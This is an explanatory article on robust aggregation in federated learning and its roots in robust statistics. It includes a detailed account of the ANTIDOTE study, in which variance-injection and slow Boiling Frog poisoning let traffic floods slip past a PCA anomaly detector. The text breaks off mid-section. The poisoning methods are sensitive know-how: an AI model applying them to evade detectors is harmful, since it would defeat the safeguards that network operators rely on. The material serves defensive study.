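# From robust anomaly detectors to Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning

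## Averages, outliers and the server that combines client updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each participant, called a client, trains the model a little on its own data and sends the resulting change to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends the updated model back. Clients can be phones, as with Google's Gboard keyboard, or institutions, such as hospitals that are not allowed to share patient records.

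Statisticians have long known that a single extreme value can ruin an average. A client that sends a false update can therefore spoil the model for everybody, and the server never sees the data that would expose it. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules replace the average with an estimate that a minority of false updates cannot move far. Researchers began to propose such rules for machine learning around 2017. Many are versions of older estimators, such as the median and the trimmed mean. Close relatives of these estimators had already protected network anomaly detectors from poisoned training data in the 2000s.

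### One round of training

The term and the standard algorithm both come from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced Federated Averaging. A survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, breaks a typical round into five steps:

1. The server samples some clients from those available. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
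2. The server broadcasts the current model weights to them.
3. Each client runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data, which means that it repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the model's error on a small batch of examples.
4. The clients send back their results and the server combines them.
5. The server applies the combined change to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

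What a client sends in step 4 is its *client update*, a vector with d coordinates, one for each weight in the model. Even the small digit recogniser in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 199,210 of them. The function that the server uses to turn n client updates into one vector is the *aggregation rule*. In Federated Averaging this is a weighted mean,

w_new = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ,

where wₖ is the model as client k returns it and pₖ is client k's share of the training examples. All clients start from the same weights, so averaging their models and averaging their changes come to the same thing. The recipe has lasted: the federated half of *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) trains on tissue images with six clients and the same size-weighted mean.

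Engineers had long split training across many machines in a data centre, where a server also averages what the workers send. But one operator owns those machines and can shuffle the data until each worker's share resembles the full dataset, whereas a phone holds whatever its owner typed or photographed. McMahan and colleagues list four differences: the clients' data follow different distributions, some clients hold far more data than others, there are very many clients, and communication is slow and unreliable.

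Each of these conditions makes it harder to detect a client that sends false updates. Honest updates already differ because the clients' data differ (*heterogeneity*), so an unusual update is weak evidence of dishonesty. The server cannot recompute an update to check it. When the clients are phones, it usually has no track record to consult either, because each device will probably take part only once in a given task and has no identifier that the server could look up, as Avent and colleagues describe the setting. Track records are easier to keep in a consortium of 2 to 100 institutions, whose members are named and take part in every round. McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that send corrupted updates, but listed them among the practical problems beyond the scope of their paper.

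### What one client can do to an average

A client that knows what the others have sent can make a weighted average come out at any value it likes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule of the form F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where V₁ to Vₙ are the client updates and the weights λ are not zero. Suppose the last client wants the server to end up with some vector U. It sends

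Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The other clients' contributions cancel and U is left over.

Suppose each update is a single number and eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which sum to 8 and have a mean of 1.0. A ninth client that wants the average to be −5 needs the nine numbers to sum to −45, so it sends −53. Without knowing the other updates, it could not hit −5 exactly, but it could still move the average arbitrarily far. Weighting the updates differently does not help, because the server would have to set the attacker's weight to zero, which it could do only if it already knew which client was the attacker.

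So the rule has to be non-linear, and statistics had several candidates ready.

The *median* of a set of numbers is the middle one after sorting, or the midpoint of the middle two when the count is even. With n clients, of which at most f are malicious, the median lies between values that honest clients sent as long as n > 2f. Attackers can only shift the middle position by a few places in the sorted list.

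For the *trimmed mean*, the server drops the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the rest. If a malicious value remains, at least f values lie above it and at least f lie below it. Only f − 1 of the other clients are malicious, so at least one honest value lies on each side. Every value in the average is therefore within the range of the honest values.

Both of these work on single numbers, but a server can apply them to vectors one coordinate at a time, as coordinate-wise rules. The *geometric median* handles the whole vector at once. It is the point x that minimises the sum of distances ‖x₁ − x‖ + … + ‖xₙ − x‖ to all the inputs, and in one dimension it reduces to the ordinary median. The mean minimises the sum of *squared* distances, which makes it sensitive to outliers because an input's pull on it grows with distance. Every input pulls on the geometric median with the same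 strength, however far away it is.

If two malicious clients join the eight honest ones and each send 100, the mean of the ten numbers is 20.8. The median is 1.05. With f = 2, the trimmed mean drops both 100s and the two lowest honest values, 0.7 and 0.8, and the remaining six values average 1.08.

| Rule | Attackers send 100 | Attackers send 1,000,000 | Corrupted inputs (of 10) that can move it without limit |
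|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 200,000.8 | 1 |
| Median | 1.05 | 1.05 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 3 |

The last column, expressed as a fraction, is the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. With n clients, the breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. It is about one half for the median and the geometric median, and no sensible estimator does better, because a corrupted majority could pass for the honest group.

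A high breakdown point rules out arbitrarily large errors, but the remaining error can still be large. Both robust estimates in the table are slightly above the honest mean because the attackers' values took places at the top of the list and trimming removed two honest clients' values from the bottom. The example is also easier to defend against than a real attack, because 100 is far from the other values and real attackers have learned to send numbers that look honest.

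### Two pictures of the adversary

Robust statistics and distributed computing arrived at the problem separately, with different ideas of what goes wrong.

The statistical line starts with John Tukey, who in 1960 asked what happens to standard methods when data deviate slightly from a normal distribution. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) names his work, with that of Peter Huber and Frank Hampel, as the origin of the field. Huber's 1964 model is the one that stuck. Every observation comes from the mixture

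(1 − α)P + αQ,

so with probability 1 − α it is a draw from the honest distribution P, and with probability α a draw from some other distribution Q. An adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P and of the estimator. It has to choose before the data exist, though, and it can only add bad points, never remove good ones.

Because the bad points occur at random, the model fixes only their expected number, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. This matters for small groups. With α = 0.2, a group of ten values will contain three or more bad ones about 32% of the time, and three are enough to break a trimmed mean that allows for two.

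Even this limited adversary can cause an error that no amount of data will remove, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) show in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. If two bell curves of unit variance have means that differ by an amount proportional to α, the adversary can choose a noise distribution for each curve so that the two mixtures are identical. An estimator with infinitely many samples would learn the mixture perfectly but could not tell which curve the honest data came from. An error of order α is therefore unavoidable, and in one dimension the median achieves that order.

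Later work, including theirs, mostly assumes a stronger adversary. In the *strong contamination model*, the adversary first looks at the sample, then replaces up to a fraction α of the points with anything it likes.

In distributed computing, the starting point was faulty machines. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) represents them as traitors among a group of generals camped around a city, who must agree on a plan by messenger. The traitors "may do anything they wish". Agreement is hard because a traitor can tell one general "attack" and another "retreat". If messages can be forged, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the total.

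Most of that difficulty disappears in federated learning, because each client talks only to the server, and the server broadcasts one model to everybody. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable. An honest majority, n > 2f, then replaces the two-thirds threshold. A second condition from Lamport and colleagues still applies, which is that a few traitors must not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They declined to define a bad plan, and said only that the generals should combine their opinions by some robust method, such as a majority vote or, later in the paper, the median.

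What also carries over is the idea of a participant with no limits on its behaviour. In the machine-learning literature a *Byzantine client* may send any vector at all, knows the aggregation rule and the other clients' updates, and may collude with other Byzantine clients. (The name covers faults as well. A client with a corrupted disk counts as Byzantine too, and is usually a much weaker opponent.)

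In Huber's model, the bad points are drawn at random, independently of the rest of the sample, whereas Byzantine attackers see the honest updates and respond to them. The strong contamination model also allows bad points to depend on the honest data, so within a single round it is nearly the same as the Byzantine model.

The other difference is that a statistician computes one estimate from one dataset, while a server computes a new estimate in every round. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of rounds for a model trained on phones at 500 to 10,000. The error from each round carries over into the model that starts the next, and the attackers also receive that model and can adjust. A bias too small to notice in a single estimate may matter a great deal after a thousand rounds, and a bound on the error of one estimate does not by itself rule this out.

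### Masking and swamping

An alternative to a robust estimator is to find and remove the outliers, then average what remains. This can fail in two opposite ways.

*Masking* happens when outliers hide one another by distorting the measure used to detect them. In the ten-client example, the mean is 20.8 and the standard deviation is 39.6, so the two values of 100 are two standard deviations above the mean. If the server discards only values more than three standard deviations from the mean, it keeps both. It would also keep them if they were a million instead of 100, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion. The server can avoid this by measuring spread robustly too. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median, is 0.2 here, and 100 is almost 500 times that far from the median.

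Colluding clients can produce masking on purpose. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that looks for the most typical vector by picking the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. In the example, one attacker sends 100 and its partner sends 12, which makes the mean of all ten values 12. Because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, the server selects the partner's 12. If the first attacker had sent 1,000, the partner could have sent 112 and been selected.

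*Swamping* is the reverse, in which a test flags good data points as outliers. Suppose the honest client that sent 1.3 had unusual data and sent 3.0 instead. The median and the median absolute deviation would not change, and 3.0 would be nearly ten of those deviations from the median. Any test strict enough to be useful would reject it. In federated learning, that client may be the only one with data on a rare disease or a minority language. A threshold loose enough to keep its update would also admit any attacker who sends 3.0.

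### Putting a number on robustness

To compare rules one needs a measure finer than the breakdown point. The usual one today is *(f, κ)-robustness*, from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and for every set S of n − f clients,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average over S. In words, the squared error against the honest average is at most κ times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. If the honest clients nearly agree, the rule has to be nearly exact, and if they are scattered it may be further off. The inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know which clients are the honest ones.

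In the ten-client example, the honest updates have a mean squared distance of 0.035 from their average. The median's squared error is about 0.07 times that value, the trimmed mean's is 0.2 times, and the plain mean's is 11,000 times. These ratios are for one attack, while κ has to bound the ratio for the worst possible inputs. The plain mean has no finite κ when f is at least 1.

For the other rules κ cannot be arbitrarily small either. Allouah and colleagues state a lower bound that applies to every aggregation rule:

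κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

An example with n = 10 clients, f = 2 of them malicious, shows where the ratio f/(n − 2f) comes from. Suppose eight clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are malicious, the honest clients all agree on 0 and their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But if those two are honest and two of the zeros came from attackers, the honest updates are six zeros and two ones, with an average of 0.25 and a mean squared distance from it of 0.1875. The rule receives the same ten numbers and still returns 0, so its squared error is 0.0625. That is one third of the spread, matching f/(n − 2f) = 2/6. The attackers in this second case were inconspicuous because they sent the same value as most honest clients, and the rule ignored the two honest clients who differed.

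The trimmed mean comes closest to the bound among the classical rules. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) gives its constant as κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)), or about 2.7 for ten clients and f = 2, against a lower bound of 0.33. This constant approaches zero as the fraction of attackers does. The constants for the two kinds of median do not, because a median of honest values generally differs from their average even when nobody attacks.

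A published value of κ may be larger than necessary, because a rule that satisfies the inequality for one κ also satisfies it for every larger one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define κ\* as the smallest constant that works for a given rule, and show that some earlier values thought to be tight were not.

The constant κ also appears in a bound on the error after many rounds of training. Allouah and colleagues analyse a server that runs gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule, where each honest client computes the exact gradient on all its data and the loss functions are smooth. Let G² be an upper limit on the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average. After T rounds, the server outputs the model it broadcast in the round with the shortest combined gradient. The squared length of the honest clients' average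 gradient at that model, which would be zero at an optimum, is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. If all honest clients have the same data, G is zero and the bound approaches zero as T grows, for any finite κ. If their data differ, part of the error remains however long training lasts, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G².

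## ANTIDOTE: robust statistics in a network anomaly detector

Seven years before McMahan and colleagues introduced Federated Averaging, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) used medians to protect a learning system from deliberate data poisoning. The group, based at Berkeley and Intel, first defeated a detector that monitors traffic in a backbone network, then rebuilt it with estimators from robust statistics. The longest account of the work is Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010).

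### A model of normal traffic

A backbone network carries traffic between sites called points of presence, where customers' data enter and leave. All the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another makes up one *flow*. Operators want to know when a flow suddenly grows, because it may be carrying a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. But they see only the total volume on each link, and a link carries many flows.

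In 2004 Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector that needs only the link volumes. They had noticed that these volumes rise and fall together, so that a measurement of several dozen links lies close to a space with far fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds that space as follows:

1. Subtract from each link its mean volume over the training period.
2. Find the direction (a weighted combination of links) along which the measurements vary most.
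3. Remove that direction from the data, find the next one at right angles to it, and repeat until there are K directions. Four were enough for the network in the experiments.
4. Split each new measurement into the part that lies in the space spanned by these K directions, the *normal subspace*, and the remainder, the *residual*. If the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold, raise an alarm.

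A flood on one flow adds the same volume to every link on that flow's route, so it pushes the measurement in a fixed direction. If this direction makes an angle φ with the normal subspace, a fraction sin φ of the push ends up in the residual. The residual contains all of the push at 90 degrees and half of it at 30 degrees. If the direction lies inside the subspace, the flood leaves no residual and raises no alarm, however large it is.

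With clean training data, traffic added to nearly any flow shows up clearly in the residual. Nelson calculated how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic added to a flow. For 99% of the flows, the median over 24 weeks was above one unit, which is possible because a flow crosses 4.5 links on average. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, where an attacker could have hidden a flood without any preparation.

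### Chaff that tilts the subspace

Because traffic patterns change, the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's data, which the attacker can contaminate. Suppose the attacker controls a router at one site and plans to flood a particular flow next week. This week they add junk traffic, or *chaff*, to the same flow. They cannot delay or delete other people's traffic, and they do not falsify the volume reports, because neighbouring sites' reports would expose the inconsistency.

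PCA picks its directions by variance alone. If the chaff adds enough variance along the target flow, one of the K directions turns towards that flow, φ shrinks, and the next week's flood leaves a smaller residual. The group called this *variance injection*. Under the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), it is a causative attack because it works through the training data, and an integrity attack because it aims to get something harmful past the detector.

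Adding a lot of chaff might attract attention to the attacker. But variance depends on squared deviations, so a small volume of chaff can raise it substantially if it is concentrated in a few intervals. Adding one unit to every five-minute interval raises the mean by one and leaves the variance unchanged, while adding 20 units to one interval in 20 raises the mean by the same amount but adds 19 to the variance.

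The group tested three ways to distribute the chaff, which differ in what the attacker knows. An uninformed attacker tosses a coin in each interval and adds a fixed amount θ if it comes up heads. A locally informed attacker can see the current volume x(t) on the link where their traffic enters, and uses a scheme called Add-More-If-Bigger. The chaff in interval t is

a(t) = (max{0, x(t) − m})^θ,

where m is usually the mean volume and θ now controls the strength of the attack. Nothing happens in quiet intervals, and peaks become higher peaks.

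The globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere in the network. No real attacker has these powers, but the group included the case to find out how far variance injection could go. They wrote the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses the chaff, within a fixed total, that lets the largest possible flood stay under the alarm threshold. The exact problem was too hard to solve, so they assumed that normal traffic varies equally in all K directions, which real traffic does not. The solution to this simplified problem puts all the chaff on the target flow's own links, although poisoning a very large flow that already dominates the subspace and shares links with the target might seem more effective.

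### Miss rates on the Abilene network

The test data came from Abilene, a backbone network in the United States with 12 points of presence and 144 flows, including those that enter and leave at the same site. Each measurement consists of the traffic volumes on 54 links, and measuring every five minutes gives 2,016 measurements a week. The group trained the detectors on one week of August 2004 and tested them on the next. They chose these weeks because unpoisoned PCA missed the fewest floods in them, which made the test conditions the most favorable to the original detector.

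The researchers injected an artificial flood into each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 intervals, one at a time, and counted the floods that raised no alarm. Nelson reports that PCA missed 3.67% of them when trained on clean data. It missed 28% after locally informed (Add-More-If-Bigger) chaff raised the mean volume on the affected links by 10%. Globally informed chaff raised the miss rate to 38% at the same volume and to more than 90% at a volume of about 30%. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, a preliminary account by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), gave 4% for clean data and 24% for the locally informed attack, so the size of the effect varies a little between reports of essentially the same experiment.

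With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector's trade-off between missed floods and false alarms was close to that of random guessing, so moving the alarm threshold does not fix the problem.

### The repair

ANTIDOTE keeps the structure of the PCA detector and replaces each non-robust estimate in it.

The first difference is how the data is centred. PCA subtracts the mean, while ANTIDOTE subtracts the geometric median, which later became an aggregation rule in federated learning.

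Second, ANTIDOTE measures spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median, instead of the standard deviation. To determine which directions count as normal, it looks for the direction along which the MAD is largest. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. The MAD has a breakdown point of one half, like the median, and a subspace built by maximising a measure of spread has the same breakdown point as that measure.

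PCA can compute its directions exactly with standard linear algebra, but no comparably efficient method exists for finding directions that maximize the MAD. ANTIDOTE therefore uses PCA-GRID, a search procedure that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. It starts from a candidate direction, rotates it towards each coordinate axis in turn through a grid of angles, keeps whichever angle gives the largest MAD, and repeats with a narrower range of angles. After finding a direction, it removes that component from the data and searches for the next. The group also tried other robust versions of PCA, and PCA-GRID withstood their attacks best.

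The third change is the alarm threshold. The original threshold assumes that the residuals follow a normal distribution. They have heavier tails, and on the residuals from PCA-GRID the old formula gave a threshold so low that it would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, whose tails are heavier, to the squared residuals. For a desired false-alarm rate β the threshold is

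c + b · ln(1/(2β)),

where c is the median of the squared residuals and b is a rescaled version of their MAD. At β = 0.001 it lies 6.2 times b above the median. A few enormous residuals in the training data hardly raise it, which guards against masking.

The geometric median, the MAD and the search procedure already existed. The group contributed the threshold, the combination, and the idea of testing it against an attacker.

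Nelson plots the miss rates of ANTIDOTE, the repaired detector, and reports that it misses about half as many floods as PCA at any level of Add-More-If-Bigger chaff. That implies a miss rate of roughly 14% at 10% chaff, still well above PCA's 3.67% without chaff. ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than PCA with no chaff but better at 5%. At 10% chaff, its trade-off between misses and false alarms stayed close to ideal, and it beat PCA on most of the 144 flows as well as on average.

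The test for false alarms in that comparison is more lenient than it looks. Nobody knew for certain which of the original intervals were benign, so the group counted traffic as normal only if it stayed close to a smoothed forecast. This excluded benign but unusual traffic, the kind most exposed to swamping.

### No attack aimed at ANTIDOTE itself

All three chaff schemes predate ANTIDOTE, and the strongest against PCA, the globally informed attack, was optimised for that detector. The ranking reversed against ANTIDOTE. The globally informed attack became the least effective, while the coin-tossing attack worked as well as it had before. Nelson points out that the globally informed chaff was not optimised for the new detector.

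To see what an attacker who knew about the MAD might do, suppose that traffic along the target flow normally follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that the attacker can add up to one unit of chaff per interval on average.

| How the attacker spends the chaff | Standard deviation | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| No chaff | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 unit in every interval | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 units in half of the intervals | 1.41 | 1.05 |
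| 20 units in one interval out of 20 | 4.47 | 0.72 |

Concentrated chaff more than quadruples the standard deviation but barely changes the MAD. Spreading the same volume over half of the intervals, as the coin-tossing scheme does, raises the MAD by 56%. Nelson similarly explains that the scheme succeeds because, when about half of the data shift by a constant amount, no subspace method can easily identify the original half.

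The breakdown point of one half gives limited protection here because it applies to the fraction of corrupted measurements, and an attacker who controls a flow can add chaff in as many of the 2,016 intervals as they like. If they add θ in half of them, the MAD approaches θ/2 and grows without limit as θ does. The limit on the attacker is instead the volume of chaff they can add without being noticed. In federated learning, a limit on the number of malicious clients constrains the attacker more firmly, because each client can corrupt only its own update.

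*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later textbook chapter on the same work, calls the repaired detector "resilient to poisoning". The experiments support this for attacks that inflate variance, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who knows how ANTIDOTE works. Nelson lists the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, although he thinks any strategy is unlikely to ruin the detector completely because it uses robust estimators.

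### The Boiling Frog attack

An attacker can spread the poisoning over several weeks. Before each retraining, the operator discards the intervals that the current detector has flagged, so a sudden burst of chaff may never reach the training data. In the *Boiling Frog* attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector trained on week one accepts most of the chaff in week two, the detector trained on week two tolerates even more, and so on until the week of the flood. This is an early example of a slow-drift attack, in which the effects of small steps add up.

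Real data was unsuitable for this test because traffic on Abilene changed so much over the six months that PCA often did badly from one week to the next even without poisoning. The group therefore generated artificial traffic from daily and weekly cycles fitted to the Abilene data. They added random noise and occasional harmless surges, but no long-term trend. Such traffic should be easy for a detector because only the attack changes from week to week.

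In the ANTIDOTE experiments, the attacker added junk traffic, called chaff, that raised the average traffic on the affected links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 15%, PCA's miss rate rose from 3.67% to over 70% in three weeks, and at 5% it reached 50% in the same time. PCA discarded only about 5% of the chaff under the three slower schedules. Under the fastest, it discarded more at first, but after a month the detector was so contaminated that its rejection rate fell to the level seen under the slower schedules.

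Nelson compares the 5% schedule with a one-week attack, which needs an increase of about 18% to reach a miss rate of 50%. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the slow attack, because three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, nearly as much added traffic as in the one-week attack. The slow attack's advantage is that no single week shows a large jump.

ANTIDOTE did much better than PCA. After ten weeks of the 1% or 2% schedule, its miss rate was below 20%, whereas PCA's had passed 50% at 2%. Under the 5% and 15% schedules, ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the growing chaff became easier to detect and ANTIDOTE rejected more of it. Under the 1% and 2% schedules, it rejected a nearly constant share of the chaff, about 9%, and the miss rate kept rising slowly, though it seemed to level off eventually. ANTIDOTE thus remained vulnerable to small steps, and all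 of these steps were again designed with PCA in mind.

### How far an attacker can drag a centre

Experiments like these cannot show how bad slow poisoning might get. In 2006, Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had worked out how bad it could get for a simpler detector. That detector accepts a new data point if it lies within a distance r of the mean of all points accepted so far, and rejects it otherwise. Accepted points stay in the training data permanently. The attacker wants the detector to accept some harmful point that lies farther than r from the mean. The attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all new data once the attack has begun.

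The best move is to place each point on the boundary of the sphere, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts it, because it passes the test exactly as an honest point at that distance would. This is an inlier-mimicking attack: every poisoned point lies within the range that the detector regards as normal. With N points already in the training data, the first attack point moves the mean by r/(N + 1), the second by r/(N + 2), and so on. After M points the mean has moved, in units of r, by

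D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M) ≤ ln(1 + M/N).

To move it by D radii the attacker therefore needs at least N(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance.

This assumes that the detector retrains after every point. If it retrains only T times, the attacker has to place whole batches against a boundary that does not move in the meantime, and Nelson's bound becomes

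M ≥ N(1 − D/T)^(−T) − N.

With a single retraining the centre cannot move by a full radius, whatever the number of points. With two, one radius costs 3N points, and with very many the cost falls to 1.72N. Frequent retraining helps the attacker. (Nelson found that dividing the points optimally among the retrainings is the same problem as stacking blocks so that they overhang the edge of a table as far as possible.)

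Nelson sees the fact that an attack needs exponentially many points as encouraging for trimmed means, since a mean that ignores everything outside a sphere is a kind of trimmed mean. But after a million points, a real shift in the traffic will move the mean no faster than an attack would, so the detector will keep rejecting traffic that has become normal.

Practical detectors therefore forget. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed the case in which the training set has a fixed size N and each new point replaces an old one. A new point then always has a weight of 1/N, however long the attack has been running. If the detector discards the equivalent of the current average each time, every attack point moves the centre by r/N, and after M points it has moved by

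D = M/N.

The result is the same on average if the detector discards a point at random, and Kloft and Laskov argue that discarding the oldest point is no safer. For a detector with 1,000 training points, the minimum number of attack points is:

| Distance to move the centre | Keeps all data | Keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
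| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Discarding old data helps the attacker because new points keep their full influence and the honest points that held the centre in place disappear. The traffic detectors in the Boiling Frog experiments were an extreme case, since they retrained each week on only the previous week's data.

Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point closest to the new one. This should preserve the variety of the training set, because an attacker who keeps sending similar points would mostly overwrite their own. The researchers simulated an attack on 100 training points in 2 to 100 dimensions. The attacker looked for the accepted position where replacing an old point would give the greatest gain in the target direction. Progress was again linear in the number of attack points, and it was faster with more dimensions. In high dimensions this rule did worse than simply discarding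 the average.

All of these results give the attacker complete control of the incoming data. If honest points keep arriving, they pull the centre back. Suppose that a fraction α of new points comes from the attacker and the honest points have their mean at the original centre. When the centre has moved by D radii, an attack point lands at D + 1 and an honest one at 0 on average, so the expected movement at each step is

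(1/N)(α(D + 1) − D).

This is zero at D = α/(1 − α), so the centre's average displacement never exceeds that value. An attacker who supplies 20% of the data can move the centre by a quarter of a radius, and moving it a full radius would take half of the data. This limit on slow drift holds for an attack of any length. A similar limit would be useful for a server that trains a model over thousands of rounds.

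The limit depends on an assumption that Kloft and Laskov call artificial, that the detector accepts every honest point even after the centre has moved. A displaced sphere begins to reject honest points on the side it has moved away from, which are the points that would have pulled it back hardest. They propose monitoring false alarms and stopping learning when there are too many. When they replaced the assumption with a cap on the false-alarm rate, they again found that the attacker could make much less progress. Experiments with real web traffic and real exploits agreed with their bounds.

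## The geometric median of means: where two fields met

ANTIDOTE centred its traffic data on the geometric median in 2009. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) used the same estimator as an aggregation rule. The server divides the clients into groups, averages the updates within each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. This applied an estimator from statistics to the problem of machines that send false information, which distributed computing researchers had studied since the early 1980s.

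### Agreement among machines that may lie

Lamport's loyal generals must agree on exactly the same plan, but machines that each hold a slightly different number, such as a sensor reading, often only need their final values to be close. Dolev and colleagues studied this problem, approximate agreement, in 1986. In each round, their machines exchange values, and each machine drops the f largest and f smallest values it has received and averages from what is left. This is essentially a trimmed mean, so the result stays within the range of the honest values, and that range shrinks over several rounds.

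Agreeing on a vector is harder than agreeing on a single number. Suppose three honest machines hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Taking the median of each coordinate gives (0, 0, 0), which is not a useful compromise because the coordinates of every weighted average of the three vectors sum to 1. Mendes and Herlihy extended approximate agreement to vectors in 2013, but according to Blanchard and colleagues, the 2013 protocol requires each machine to do on the order of n^d computations, where n is the number of machines and d is the number of coordinates. For ten robots choosing a meeting point in a plane or a room, n^d is 100 or 1,000. For ten clients training McMahan and colleagues' small digit recogniser, which has 199,210 weights, it is 10^199,210.

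*Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) extends the problem of agreeing on a number to optimisation. Each of n agents has its own convex cost function of a single variable x, and the honest agents must settle on the same x, ideally the one with the lowest average cost. The earlier condition n > 3f applies again because there is no trusted server.

Su and Vaidya had already proved in the first report of the series, *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015), that no algorithm can always minimise the honest agents' average cost when some agents are Byzantine. They therefore settled for minimising some weighted average of the honest agents' costs. With ten agents, two of them Byzantine, their algorithm guarantees a weight of at least 1/12 to six of the eight honest agents. The other two may have no influence, and no algorithm can guarantee influence to more than six.

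In a 2016 conference paper, Su and Vaidya used trimming, as Dolev and colleagues had, to solve the one-dimensional problem. Blanchard and colleagues called that work "an important step towards Byzantine-tolerant machine learning", but it covered only models with one weight, which are of little practical use. A second paper by Su and Vaidya handled several dimensions, but only when the answer came from a finite set, which rules out gradient descent.

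### Medians of averages

Statisticians had started grouping data for a different reason, to estimate means when even uncorrupted observations are sometimes extremely large. The median-of-means method, which goes back to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983, splits the observations into k groups of size b, averages each group and takes the median of the k averages.

If single observations have standard deviation σ, the average of a group of b observations has standard deviation σ/√b. By Chebyshev's inequality, this average misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√b with probability at most one quarter, whatever the distribution. The median of the group averages can miss by that much only if at least half of them do. This happens at most 1.4% of the time with 20 groups and less than 0.06% with 40. The argument assumes honest data, but the method also protects against malicious data, because a false observation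 can spoil only the average of the group that contains it.

In work first circulated in 2013, Stanislav Minsker extended the method to vectors by replacing the median with the geometric median. Feng, Xu and Mannor (2014), in *Distributed Robust Learning*, used his result to speed up robust statistics on large datasets. They split the data evenly among k machines. Each machine runs some robust method on its share and reports one estimate, and a final machine takes the geometric median of the k estimates.

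Suppose the method can withstand up to 50% outliers and there are 100 machines. If the last step were an average, an adversary could ruin the result by putting all the outliers on one machine, which takes just over 0.5% of the data. With the geometric median, the adversary has to corrupt half of the data on half of the machines, or 25% of the total. In general, if the method has a breakdown point of λ and there are k machines, the geometric median lowers the breakdown point to λ/2 in the worst case, whereas an average lowers it to λ/k.

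The divided method can work better than running the robust method on all the data at once, depending on how the outliers are distributed among the machines. In one simulation with 60% outliers, half of the machines had 80% outliers and the other half had 40%. The geometric median still gave a usable answer, while the robust method failed on the full dataset. Feng and colleagues also simulated communication errors by flipping the sign of 30% of the entries in a tenth of the estimates. The error was 0.31 with the geometric median and 0.78 with averaging. This simulation covered only accidental errors, and an attacker would choose the false values more carefully.

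Each machine in this scheme reports only once, so it needs enough data to fit the whole model by itself, which a phone does not have.

### Gradient descent on group means

Chen and colleagues kept the geometric median but applied it to gradients, in every round of training. Their paper names Google's Gboard as an example of the setting. There are N training examples, spread evenly over n clients, of which up to f are Byzantine. The attackers know all the data, the server's program and even its random choices, and they may control a different set of f clients in each round. Training runs as follows:

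1. Before the first round, the server divides the clients into k groups of b = n/k.
2. In each round it broadcasts the current weights. Each client computes the gradient on all its data and sends it back.
3. The server averages the gradients in each group.
4. It computes the geometric median of the k group means.
5. It moves the weights a fixed step in the opposite direction to the result.

With k = 1 this is ordinary averaging, and with k = n it is the geometric median of the individual updates.

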